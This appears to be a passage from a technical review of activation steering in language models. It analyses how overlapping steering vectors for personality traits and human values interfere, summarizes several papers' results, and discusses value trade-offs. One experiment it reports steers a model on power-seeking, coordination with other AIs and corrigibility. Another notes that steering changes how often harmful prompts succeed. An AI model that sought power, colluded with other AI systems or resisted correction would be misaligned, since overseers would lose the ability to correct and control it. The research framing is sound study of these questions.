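When two values are weakly related, projection barely weakens the effect. At a cosine of 0.87, the developer must either push twice as hard or accept half the effect. Moving two such values in opposite directions takes an even larger push. Raising $a$ by 1 while lowering $b$ by 1 takes a push of length $\sqrt{2/(1-c)}$, where $c$ is the cosine. That comes to 3.9, compared with 1.03 for raising both by 1.

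The same reasoning applies to several values at once. If $R^2$ is the share of $a$'s squared length that lies in the space spanned by the other directions, keeping all the other values fixed requires a push of length $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

Longer pushes are risky because a model's later layers learned to process the states that real text produces. If texts that express one value usually express the other too, states that are high on only the first are rare. A long push may therefore produce a state that the later layers handle badly.

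In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered models along the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The directions for openness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.68. Making all five directions perpendicular weakened the steering substantially, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They argue that the parts the traits share help the model write coherently, and that steering without those parts pushes the model's activations outside their natural range.

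A simpler possible cause is that the perpendicular vectors were too weak. Given the reported cosines, a push of length 1 that leaves the other four readings unchanged would raise the openness reading by only 0.65. Pushing harder would restore the effect if weakness was the cause, but would make the problem worse if the vectors took the model outside its normal range.

### Projection and a change of coordinates

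"Orthogonalizing" can also mean something quite different from projection. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, leave the original vectors as they are and change how they describe the model's state. Ignoring any part of the state outside the plane of the two vectors, they write it as:

$$h=z_1a+z_2b$$

In a town where one street runs east and another runs north-east, someone who drives along the north-east street also moves east. But if they record their position as a number of blocks along each street, only the number for the north-east street changes. The streets would look perpendicular on graph paper with these two numbers as axes.

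In the same way, raising $z_1$ by 1 leaves $z_2$ unchanged but still moves the state by the original vector $a$, so the reading on $b$ changes by $c$. The new coordinates therefore don't remove the overlap. Adding fixed amounts to $z_1$ and $z_2$ is the same as adding the two original vectors in those amounts.

The coordinates do make a difference when a developer sets a trait to a chosen level. Ordinary steering moves every state by the same amount. Ogasawara and colleagues also propose moving each state to the same position along the direction, wherever it starts. If the vectors overlap, the result then depends on which trait is set first, because setting coordination after power changes the level of power, and setting power after coordination changes the level of coordination. Setting $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives the same result in either order.

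The researchers tested this on the older model Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, wealth-seeking, coordination with other AIs and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The score measures how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the trait. The table gives how much one trait's score typically varied as they changed the steering strength on another, so lower is better. The directions for power-seeking and coordination had a cosine of 0.87.

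| Method | Power, as coordination changes | Average over five closely related pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 2.17 | 1.51 |
| Set both, measured trait first | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| Set both, measured trait second | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Set both in the new coordinates | 1.11 | 0.83 |

The new coordinates removed the effect of order, as Ogasawara and colleagues prove they must, but they mostly redistributed the interference. Without them, the average over the two orders is 0.67, lower than 0.83.

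The trait set second did best, probably because its reading ended exactly on target. In the new coordinates, $z_1$ ends on target, but the reading on $a$ still depends on how much of $b$ the state contains. So for power, coordination and corrigibility, behaviour seems to follow the readings more closely than the new coordinates. For pairs with wealth-seeking, the two methods hardly differed. A developer could also set both readings at once, but that would require the longer pushes in the first table.

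### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues' main example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic, meaning it shouldn't just tell patients what they want to hear. The figures are the percentages of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
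| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, by setting in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Lowering sycophancy alone reduced the model's warmth by more than half. Adding the warmth vector as well hardly helped. At the same level of sycophancy, the new methods recovered about 40% of the warmth lost under this joint steering, but warmth remained almost 20 points below its original level.

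According to the paper's formulas, adding in the new coordinates is the same as adding the vectors, so the rise from 30 to 42 must come from something other than the coordinates, such as a difference in step sizes. The table also has no result for setting both traits without the new coordinates, so it doesn't show what the coordinates contributed to the last row.

The remaining loss may come from the limits of the model's normal range of activations. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the activations for their training texts, the region for warm but unsycophantic text was mostly empty. They had tried to avoid this gap by writing warm and cold versions of each answer that agreed with the user to the same degree. Warm answers also tended to be longer, even though they tried to control length, so the warmth vector may partly represent length.

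### Whether side effects follow the angle

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in favour of orthogonality. Its method, MAT-Steer, learns separate vectors for making a model more truthful, less toxic and less biased, and penalises the squared cosine between each pair. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.91% without steering, 59.69% with MAT-Steer without the penalty, and 61.94% with the full method. Adding the penalty to a bare version of the method raised accuracy by only about half a point, from 53.82% to 54.37%.

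So the penalty probably helps a little, but these comparisons measure only accuracy on TruthfulQA. A test of independent control would show whether the toxicity and bias vectors change truthfulness. The penalty discourages overlap but allows it, and Nguyen and colleagues say some overlap is useful when attributes are related. They introduced the penalty to stop vectors from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't depend on the sign of the overlap, so it also discourages vectors that reinforce each other. The penalty on dependent parameter updates in Multi-Value Alignment has the same limitation.

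Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* They compared six versions of the Big Five vectors, from unmodified to exactly perpendicular. They steered each trait up and down, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the absolute differences in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B.

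| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original vectors | Change in that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest change in another trait, original vectors | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
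| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% on average, from 3.08 to 2.86. In a second model, Ministral-8B, it fell from 2.62 to 2.24. Average steering strength hardly changed in either model, unlike in the 2025 paper, but the answers became less fluent. Llama steered towards openness scored about 4.4 out of 5 for fluency with perpendicular vectors, compared with 5.0 in the earlier work.

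The way Bhandari and colleagues made the vectors perpendicular explains part of this result. They turned all the vectors away from one another by as little as possible, so each new vector is perpendicular to the other new ones but not to the other originals. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.68, as openness and extraversion had in the earlier paper, this method turns each by just over 21 degrees. The new openness vector still has a cosine of 0.37 with the original extraversion vector. If side effects were proportional to this cosine, they should have fallen by almost half.

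The measurements may exaggerate the remaining side effects. Scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so steering this strong may have pushed several traits close to their limits, where a reduction in side effects would be hard to see. The judge's general impression of an answer may also influence its score for each trait. If the judge rates any cheerful answer as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, some of the apparent side effects come from its ratings rather than the model.

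Even with perfect measurements, a right angle between directions would not guarantee independent behaviour. Let $s_b(h)$ be the score for trait $b$ that the model's behaviour receives when its state is $h$. A small push $v$ changes it by approximately:

$$\Delta s_b\approx\nabla s_b(h)\cdot v$$

A push has no side effect on $b$ if it is perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla s_b$. But researchers usually make the push perpendicular to the direction extracted for $b$. That direction can differ from the gradient because activations that accompany a trait don't necessarily cause the behaviour.

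Overlapping vectors can have small side effects. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted a vector for each end of each Big Five trait. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Steering with the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale but carelessness by only 15.4, or 18% as much. The careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points at half the steering strength, so the side effect wasn't small because carelessness is hard to change.

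The side effects also added up exactly. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector, at the lower strength, raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4. Feng and colleagues conclude that vectors need be only roughly orthogonal for predictable control. This is encouraging, but they tested only one correlated pair, and other pairs overlapped more, such as calm and dependable, which had a cosine of 0.75.

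These two papers' results differ partly because, for each trait, Bhandari and colleagues report the largest of four side effects, while Feng and colleagues report the effect on one related trait. Still, side effects were large when the vectors were perpendicular and small when their cosine was 0.60. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that the cosine predicts side effects poorly.

Steering can also affect behavior outside the list of traits. Feng and colleagues tested the model with prompts designed to get harmful answers. These prompts succeeded 25.3% of the time without steering, 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and 20.5% with the vector for its opposite, "consistent". Making the personality vectors perpendicular to one another would not necessarily have prevented this, because the model's tendency to refuse isn't one of the traits.

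### Other ways to reduce interference

Some gains that researchers attribute to orthogonality may come from other parts of their methods. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far they could move one trait while steering a related one. With the second trait turned down, the average range was 1.55 for adding vectors and 3.22 for setting levels, with or without the new coordinates. With the second trait turned up, it was 1.79 for adding vectors, 3.04 for setting levels and 3.51 for setting levels in the new coordinates. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting levels instead of adding vectors.

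Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together worked slightly worse with the new coordinates. Setting levels gave scores of 78.5, 95.0 and 69.5 with them, and 84.0, 96.0 and 72.0 without them. Results on the newer Qwen3-8B were mixed. Setting levels in the new coordinates gave a larger average range than adding vectors when the second trait was turned down (0.69 against 0.54), but a smaller one when it was turned up (0.38 against 0.62).

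MAT-Steer also uses a learned gate to avoid interference. For each token (a word or part of a word), the gate scales each vector by a number from 0 to 1. On a set of toxic texts, this number averaged 0.61 for the toxicity vector and 0.14 for the others. The angle between two vectors matters less if they rarely act strongly on the same token.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train each steering direction to work when the earlier ones are also applied. They first train a linear classifier to separate texts that are high and low on one trait, and use its direction for steering. They then push the model's activations along that direction by random amounts and train the classifier for the next trait on a mixture of pushed and normal activations. Because the pushes are random, the second classifier learns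 to ignore them as noise.

A simplified case shows how this separates the directions. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction, with variance 1, and the random pushes add variance $s^2$ along the first direction $a$. If a classifier trained without pushes would find $b$, the best linear classifier now finds:

$$w=b-\frac{s^2c}{1+s^2}\,a,\qquad a\cdot w=\frac{c}{1+s^2}$$

With no pushes, $w$ is the original $b$. As the pushes grow, $w$ approaches $b-ca$, the result of projection, so moderate pushes produce a partial projection. In the experiments, the cosines between the directions did fall sharply.

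Hoppe and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 rated each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a large rise usually means the text has become incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
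| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random choice of layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training changed all three traits much more and damaged the text far less. This is the clearest success among these experiments, though the text was still less predictable than without steering. Hoppe and colleagues warn that steering strengths far outside the training range can push activations into "undefined territory".

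They attribute the success to more orthogonal directions. But sequential training also prepares each classifier for the states that occur during steering, which may matter more. Making the separately trained directions orthogonal, without the extra training, would help distinguish these explanations. The directions also act at different layers, which makes the angle between them harder to interpret. Steering at randomly chosen layers barely shifted the traits as intended, so a direction also has to be applied at the right layers.

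### From personality traits to values

Most of this evidence concerns personality traits, whose overlaps may differ in kind from those between values. In the 2025 paper by Bhandari and colleagues, the neuroticism direction had a negative cosine with each of the other four trait directions, from −0.41 to −0.55, while those four all had positive cosines with one another. This looks like a contrast between desirable and undesirable personalities that all five directions share, and removing it would be similar to centring. Value directions may also contain such a component, but much of the overlap left after removing it may represent which values are compatible and which conflict.

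The work on power-seeking and wealth-seeking, whose directions had a cosine of 0.73, comes closest to a test on values. Schwartz counts both as parts of power, so it tested compatible values. The questions were also about an AI's own ambitions, which may not involve the same representations as human values. None of these experiments tested whether two values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, such as power and universalism, can be separated.

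The same algebra applies to value directions, but it allows less independent control. If ten value directions lay on a perfect circle in a plane, fixing the readings on any two would fix the other eight as well, unless the two were exact opposites, because any push that left both readings unchanged would be perpendicular to the plane. The ten directions that Han and colleagues extracted lie only roughly in a plane, so some independent control is still possible, but it would often require long pushes.

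Centring makes complete independence impossible. Centred directions add up to zero, so their readings do too, and a push that leaves all but one of the readings unchanged must also leave the last one unchanged. Uncentred directions don't have this restriction, but they can overlap heavily. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* reports value directions with cosines between 0.7 and 0.85. At those cosines, changing one value by a given amount while holding even one other still would take a push 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as changing it without that constraint.

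Independent control is most plausible for a few weakly related values, whose vectors need little correction. For closely related or opposed values, a developer first has to decide whether spill-over from one to another is undesirable. If it is, they should compare the original and projected vectors at strengths that change the target value equally. Otherwise, a projected security vector could appear to preserve self-direction only because it steers more weakly. The comparison should also include fluency and values that the projection wasn't meant to keep constant, since the projected vector may shift side effects to them.

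## Whether steering one value should move the others

Suppose a developer steers a model towards security, and the model also comes to favour tradition more and self-direction less. Researchers disagree about whether this spill-over, a change in values other than the steered one, is a fault. Chen and Shen (2026), in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*, count it as a drawback. Abootorabi and colleagues would count this example as a success, because tradition, which is compatible with security, rose and self-direction, which is opposed to it, fell. Because the two groups measure different things, their findings conflict less than their judgements about spill-over.

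### Spill-over as a tax

Chen and Shen argue that a developer who tries to change one value loses precision whenever other values change with it. They count any such unintended change as a tax "regardless of its perceived valence", even if it makes the model kinder.

To measure it, Chen and Shen had a language model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, such as obedience or curiosity, it also wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 pairs of scene and action. In a breakfast scene, for example, pouring plenty of syrup on the pancakes expresses hedonism. The model under test rates actions on a five-point scale before and after steering, and Chen and Shen convert its ratings into shifts on Schwartz's ten values.

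The experiments tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. Prompts steered the models with two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently favour or reject a value. The main experiments reinforced security and suppressed power, stimulation and hedonism.

They define two measures of spill-over. One is the average shift in another value, divided by the size of the average shift in the target. The other, which they call the tax, depends on whether the shifts in two values correlate across the test items. These can give opposite answers, as this invented example of steering towards security shows:

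| Item | Shift in security | Shift in self-direction | Shift in tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation with security | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Self-direction falls by as much as security rises but adds nothing to security's tax. Tradition adds the maximum possible amount, even though it doesn't change on average. Most developers would worry more about the fall in self-direction, but the main results use the correlations.

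Chen and Shen put the correlations into a 10 × 10 matrix $R$ and summarize it in one number:

$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\|R\|_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

Here $\|R\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. In the main experiments, nVAT ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, so including those ten entries would make nVAT at least 1. The reported scores must therefore leave them out. If the other 90 entries have a typical size of $r$ (their root mean square), then:

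$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\sqrt{90\,r^2}}{\sqrt{10}}=3r$$

The typical correlation is therefore only 0.03 to 0.05, so the shifts in two values typically share at most about 0.25% of their variance. Even if a single pair of values accounted for the entire highest score, its correlation would be 0.34. The maximum possible nVAT is 3, and ten values whose shifts were as closely related as people's ratings of Schwartz's 19 values would score about 0.9.

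These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steering entangles a model's values, because Chen and Shen themselves say that a small nVAT means the values adjust almost independently. The small amount of coordination may still be real. With 9,002 independent test items, chance would produce an nVAT of about 0.03, well below the reported scores. But the items come from only about 80 scenes, so they may not be independent, and chance could produce a higher score. The measure could also miss some coordination, because each action was written for one value and may have little to do with the other nine.

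The tax also barely depends on how well the steering works. With eight examples, suppressing hedonism had an effect of 0.83 in Gemini and 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, but nVAT was 0.13 in both. Trying to suppress stimulation in GPT-4o-mini increased it instead, and nVAT was still 0.12. Much of the tax may therefore have little to do with steering. Measuring the tax with irrelevant examples in the prompt would show how much.

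Chen and Shen also compared two ways of training Qwen and concluded that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, changes the target value at a lower tax than DPO does. That holds for stimulation, where fine-tuning had an average effect of 0.25 and DPO 0.08 at the same tax of 0.11. But for power, fine-tuning had a slightly lower tax and no useful effect (−0.01, against 0.09 for DPO).

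Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest taxes. These three values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so Chen and Shen conclude that their measure recovers the circle. This is weak evidence, because a value's tax measures how strongly it moves with the other values, but not which ones or in which direction. Three values picked at random from the ten would be neighbours one time in 12. The taxes were also fairly equal across values, and strong links often joined values far apart on the circle. A proper test would compare the signed correlations with the circle.

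One of Chen and Shen's examples shows why side effects matter whatever the average correlation is. At a crowded health fair, the unsteered model offers to guide families to services and watch their children. When steered against power, it avoids stepping in and waits quietly. Power is opposite benevolence on the circle, so the theory predicts that the steered model would help more. Chen and Shen picked examples with large changes, so this one may not be typical, but a developer would still want to know about it.

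### Spill-over as a sign of success

Abootorabi and colleagues steer a model towards each of 20 values in turn and test it on all 20. This gives a 20 × 20 transfer matrix with 380 entries for pairs of different values. The entry for security and tradition, for example, is the change in how often the model picks the answer expressing tradition over the neutral one after steering towards security.

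Some steering directions raise almost every score, and some values are easy to raise whatever the direction. The paper subtracts each row's average and each column's average to remove both effects. A value can then count as suppressed even if the model chose it more often than before. For example, if steering towards security raises conformity by 12 points, achievement by 8 and self-direction by 4, subtracting the average of 8 leaves 4, 0 and −4, so self-direction counts as suppressed. A general rise is plausible because the alternative answer is always neutral, so any vector that makes the model prefer value-laden answers would raise every score.

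They then score the matrix against the circle. The main score multiplies each centred entry by the cosine that a perfect circle predicts for that pair and averages the products, so it's high when neighbours rise and opposites fall. A second score measures only how steadily the effects decline with distance around the circle, regardless of their size, and is 1 for a perfect decline.

On the second score, the four methods that compare activations got 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. The three methods optimized on the model's output got 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative scores in Llama. Each score is based on only ten averages, so anything below about 0.65 could easily be chance, but the methods that compare activations scored higher in both models.

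This helps explain why some vectors steer well without reproducing the circle. Their side effects don't follow the circle, as they should if harmless noise were merely hiding the true directions. This supports Abootorabi and colleagues' view that these vectors rely on shortcuts.

The paper's strongest claim is that the angles between a method's value directions predict its side effects better than its success on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, how closely the angles matched Schwartz's circle of values had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the main transfer score, compared with 0.78 for success on the target. With only 14 data points, the margins of error are roughly 0.55 to 0.95 and 0.4 to 0.95, so this difference is very little evidence for the claim. The gap was larger (0.18) on a score based on Schwartz's groups of values.

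The two predictors are also hard to separate in Llama, where the three methods with the best geometry raised the target by 18 to 20 points and the other four raised it by only 6 to 7.5. Qwen is more informative because most of the methods steered it about equally well but had different side effects.

The overlap between the texts for different values could inflate these results, because the same argument might appear in the training texts for one value and the test questions for its neighbour. Abootorabi and colleagues tested how this overlap affected the angles, but not how it affected transfer.

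### Asking for several values at once

Developers can also steer by describing a person in the prompt. Kim and colleagues told ten models to answer as someone who strongly values (+2), slightly values (+1), slightly rejects (−1) or strongly rejects (−2) particular values. They then used a language model to rate how strongly the answers expressed each value.

When a prompt asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up. Asking for one strongly and the other slightly moved the models' answers in about that proportion. When the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one over the other, even if the prompt rejected both. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one sharply while the other fell only slightly or even rose. But a person can reject both by living austerely and ignoring convention.

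When a prompt steered five values at once (one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2), the value at +2 largely determined the result. The rejected values mostly weakened without turning negative. If a prompt steered strongly towards universalism and strongly against benevolence, the push towards universalism usually had the larger effect and brought benevolence back towards neutral. Steering strongly towards universalism could also lower conformity, even when the prompt was meant to raise conformity slightly.

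The circle explains the first of these effects better than the second. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours, but universalism and conformity are only two steps apart among the ten values, a distance at which a perfect circle predicts mild compatibility. The models may instead be drawing on a stereotype of people who care about all of humanity. A prompt that describes a person makes this more likely, because the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

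### Components that serve more than one value

Some spill-over may come from how a model is built. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* trained a classifier on each attention head's output to find the heads that best distinguish, say, honest from dishonest answers. It then shrank the output of the top 15% of heads for each value to a thousandth of its size. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the honesty score from 0.68 to 0.21, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads cut it only to 0.57.

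The heads for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty overlap substantially, which helps to explain why disabling one value's heads also affected the others. But steering one value need not move another that shares its heads. Disabling a head removes everything it does, whereas steering pushes its output in one direction. In most of the heads that harmlessness and honesty share, the directions for the two values are close to a right angle, so steering one would hardly change the reading on the other. The disabling experiment therefore probably overstates how much steering one value would affect the others.

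Steering did produce one apparent trade-off. When the researchers strengthened six qualities together in Qwen3-8B, honesty rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and helpfulness from 0.76 to 0.80 on one dataset, but harmlessness fell from 0.70 to 0.66. On another dataset, it fell from 0.66 to 0.60. Each dataset had 200 questions, so either drop could be due to chance, but harmlessness fell at all three steering strengths on both datasets. None of the six qualities is one of Schwartz's values, and some, such as verbosity, are matters of style, so these results provide little evidence about Schwartz's circle.

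### Should a model copy human correlations?

One argument for copying the relations among human values is that it makes side effects predictable. A developer who strengthens tradition, for example, knows to check stimulation first. Copying can also help when a model can take only a few steering vectors at once, a limit that matters for *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which steers models towards individual users' values. Because each vector also moves the response towards compatible values and away from opposed ones, a few can represent more of a person's profile.

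A second argument is that a model standing in for survey respondents should reproduce how their values go together, or it will simulate a population that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the data in an opinion survey. Qwen3-32B predicted a group's most common answers with 56.6% accuracy when the prompt just named the group, and 59.1% when it described the group's profile. However, they measured every value in the profile, so this result supports measuring people's values at least as much as inferring some values from others.

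Fidelity to a population also doesn't require steering to move other values by a fixed amount. Suppose security and conformity have a correlation of 0.5 across people. If a model sets each simulated person's conformity to exactly half their security (in standard deviations), the correlation in the simulated population will be 1. To get 0.5, it has to let people vary:

$$\text{conformity}=0.5\times\text{security}+\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\times\text{noise}$$

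The noise term, with a standard deviation of 1, represents everything about a person's conformity that their security doesn't predict. It accounts for three quarters of the variance in conformity. Leaving it out would mean treating a general tendency as if it held exactly for every person.

The same point applies to people who combine opposed values. In the surveys from 104 countries, openness to change and conservation had an average correlation of −0.73, the strongest opposition in the data. If two values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of people above average on one who are also above average on the other is:

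$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Openness and conservation are the most opposed pair, with a correlation of $r=-0.73$, yet about 24% of the people who score above average on openness also score above average on conservation. The figure is 31% for self-enhancement and self-transcendence, whose correlation was −0.56. A model that always lowers one value when it raises the other would misdescribe these people.

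A deeper objection is that a correlation between two values doesn't justify changing one when someone steers the other. People who value security also tend to value conformity, but this doesn't show that a person who wants to be safer should conform more, or would want to. The correlation might come from upbringing or from fear of punishment, and someone who asks for safety hasn't endorsed either.

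Correlations can also carry prejudice. A model that copied the link between valuing societal security and fearing immigration might give answers more suspicious of immigrants when a user asked only for a safer neighbourhood. The correlation could hold across the population and still be a bad basis for advice.

These objections are convincing for a model that acts for one person, but they leave a use for human correlations as a first guess. Suppose a model knows that a user's concern for security is one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.5, its best guess for the user's conformity is +0.5. If the user then fills in a questionnaire and scores −1 on conformity, with a typical error of half a standard deviation, the model should combine the two. The guess has a variance of 0.75 and the answer has an error variance of 0.25, so the answer gets three times the weight:

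$$\frac{1\times0.5+3\times(-1)}{1+3}=-0.625$$

The population's influence shrinks as the model learns more about the person. An explicit instruction differs from a questionnaire score because it is the user's decision about what the model should do, so the model shouldn't average it with what other people tend to want.

### More security without more conformity

Suppose a woman who lives alone asks an assistant to give more weight to safety in its advice, but not to push her to do what others expect. On a perfect circle of ten values, security is two steps from conformity and directly opposite self-direction. A model that copied the circle and raised security by 1 would raise conformity by 0.31 and lower self-direction by 1. It would do well on Abootorabi and colleagues' transfer test while ignoring her request not to be pushed to conform. It would also make her less independent, which she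 didn't ask for and, given her request, probably doesn't want.

Chen and Shen aim to change only the target value, which fits her request better, but their tax wouldn't reliably detect changes in other values. If conformity rose by the same amount in every answer, the rise wouldn't correlate with security and would add nothing to the tax. Her developer should look at the average change in each value.

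A single score for security minus conformity wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show which value moved. If the difference rises by 2, security may have risen by 2, conformity may have fallen by 2, or security may have risen by 1 while conformity fell by 1. Only the first outcome is exactly what she asked for. *Model vs. User* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps to its assigned values in long conversations, acknowledges this limitation in its own measure.

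The test questions also have to separate security from conformity. Asking whether to wear a seat belt doesn't, because the safe choice is also the expected one. A better question is whether someone should install a door camera that her neighbours consider unfriendly. A model that has gained only security should recommend the camera more often. If it has gained conformity too, its answers may start to cite the neighbours' disapproval as a concern.

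Precise wording may help the developer get this result. When Kim and colleagues told models to strongly reject conformity, the models' answers still scored 4.7 for conformity on a scale from −10 to 10. When they told models to reject its two parts instead (following rules and avoiding upsetting people), the score fell to −1.7. So rather than naming security and conformity, the developer could write in the prompt that she cares about her personal safety and doesn't mind upsetting her neighbours. A developer who steers with vectors could also remove the overlap between the two directions, but would still need to check the model's answers.

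Steering one value would still affect others to some extent because of the choices she faces. If she asks about hiking alone at night, any safer plan may be less adventurous, and the assistant should tell her so. But if one plan is safer and keeps her independence, and the assistant instead recommends going with a group because that is what careful people do, it has put a correlation among other people ahead of her request.

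## What the geometry does and does not settle about trade-offs between values

The woman who wants to hike at night has to give up adventure for safety only if every safer route is also duller. If a ridge path is both safer and more exciting than the forest track, she can have more of both. Survey ratings of security and stimulation don't show which paths exist, and neither does the angle between their directions in a model.

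Three things are distinct: how the importance of two values correlates across people, the angle between their directions in a model, and whether a situation forces a choice between them. People who rate benevolence highly tend to rate universalism highly too, but someone with 100 dollars to give can't give all of it both to a sister who is behind on her rent and to famine relief abroad. Achievement and benevolence are opposed across people, yet a surgeon can serve both in one operation. The angle also may not match the correlation. Llama 2 had similar directions for the opposed values of security and self-direction, but a curfew that made people safer would still restrict their freedom.

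Chen and Shen likewise argue that trade-offs arise only when a concrete scene makes several values relevant. The spill-over they measured differs from a trade-off, because steering one value can shift another even when nothing in the scene requires it.

### Ten hours for care and career

Suppose Ana has ten hours a week to split between caring for her father and building her career. How much people value care might be completely uncorrelated with how much they value career, and a model might represent the two values at a right angle. Ana would still have less time for her career if she spent more of those hours caring for her father.

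Say that care matters twice as much to her. If every hour does as much good as the one before, and she spends $h$ hours on care, her total is:

$$2h+(10-h)=10+h$$

This is highest when $h=10$, so maximizing a plain weighted sum assigns all ten hours to care. Weights of 1.01 to 1 would give the same result.

More realistically, the first hour with her father does more good than the tenth. If the benefit grows with the square root of the hours, her total is $2\sqrt h+\sqrt{10-h}$. At the best split, moving a few minutes from one activity to the other gains nothing, so the two slopes are equal:

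$$\frac{1}{\sqrt h}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{10-h}}$$

Squaring both sides gives $h=4(10-h)$, so she should spend eight hours on care and two on her career.

| Hours for care | Hours for career | Plain weighted sum | Total with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 6.32 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 6.71 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |

All four splits are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where one value can't be served better without serving another worse. Five hours of care, three of career and two wasted would not be on it, because Ana could put the wasted hours into either activity. The frontier doesn't show which split she should choose, because that depends on how much weight she gives each value.

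To find the frontier, we compare the splits on care and on career separately, so the angle between the two axes doesn't affect which ones are on it. Redrawing the graph with its axes at 60 degrees would change the shape of the curve, but the same splits would lie on it.

New options change the frontier. Suppose Ana can take a job at her father's day centre, where each hour is worth 0.6 hours spent only on care plus 0.6 hours spent only on her career. Ten hours there are worth six hours of each, more than the five of each she gets from an even split. Her split of eight hours of care and two of career is no longer on the frontier either, because spending a third of her time at the centre and the rest on care alone would give her the equivalent of about 8.7 hours of care and two of career. If each hour at the centre counted fully for both, the frontier would shrink to a single point and the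 trade-off would disappear, even though her priorities and the model's directions had not changed.

The frontier for language models also depends on the available options. Xu and colleagues define Pareto optimality relative to a given set of models, so a model can be on the frontier only because nobody has trained a better one.

Developers who don't want the all-or-nothing result of a plain weighted sum can use Chebyshev scalarization, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes as a way to keep safety above a required threshold. In its usual form, this rule minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score. If every hour does equal good, Ana's weighted shortfalls are $2(10-h)$ for care and $h$ for career, and the larger one is smallest at 6 hours 40 minutes of care. Because the rule only balances shortfalls, a guaranteed minimum for safety has to be a separate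 constraint.

### When the angle does set the frontier

There is one important case in which the angle matters directly. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, considers a developer who can push a model's internal state in any direction, as long as the push is no longer than $B$. The gain in a quality is the dot product of the push with that quality's direction. Young's two qualities are safety and capability, but the calculation works for any two values. If their directions are at an angle $\alpha$ and the second value gains $c$, the most the first can gain is:

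$$s=c\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-c^2}$$

The table shows what this allows, as a share of $B$.

| Angle | Largest gain in one value with the other held still | Largest equal gain in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

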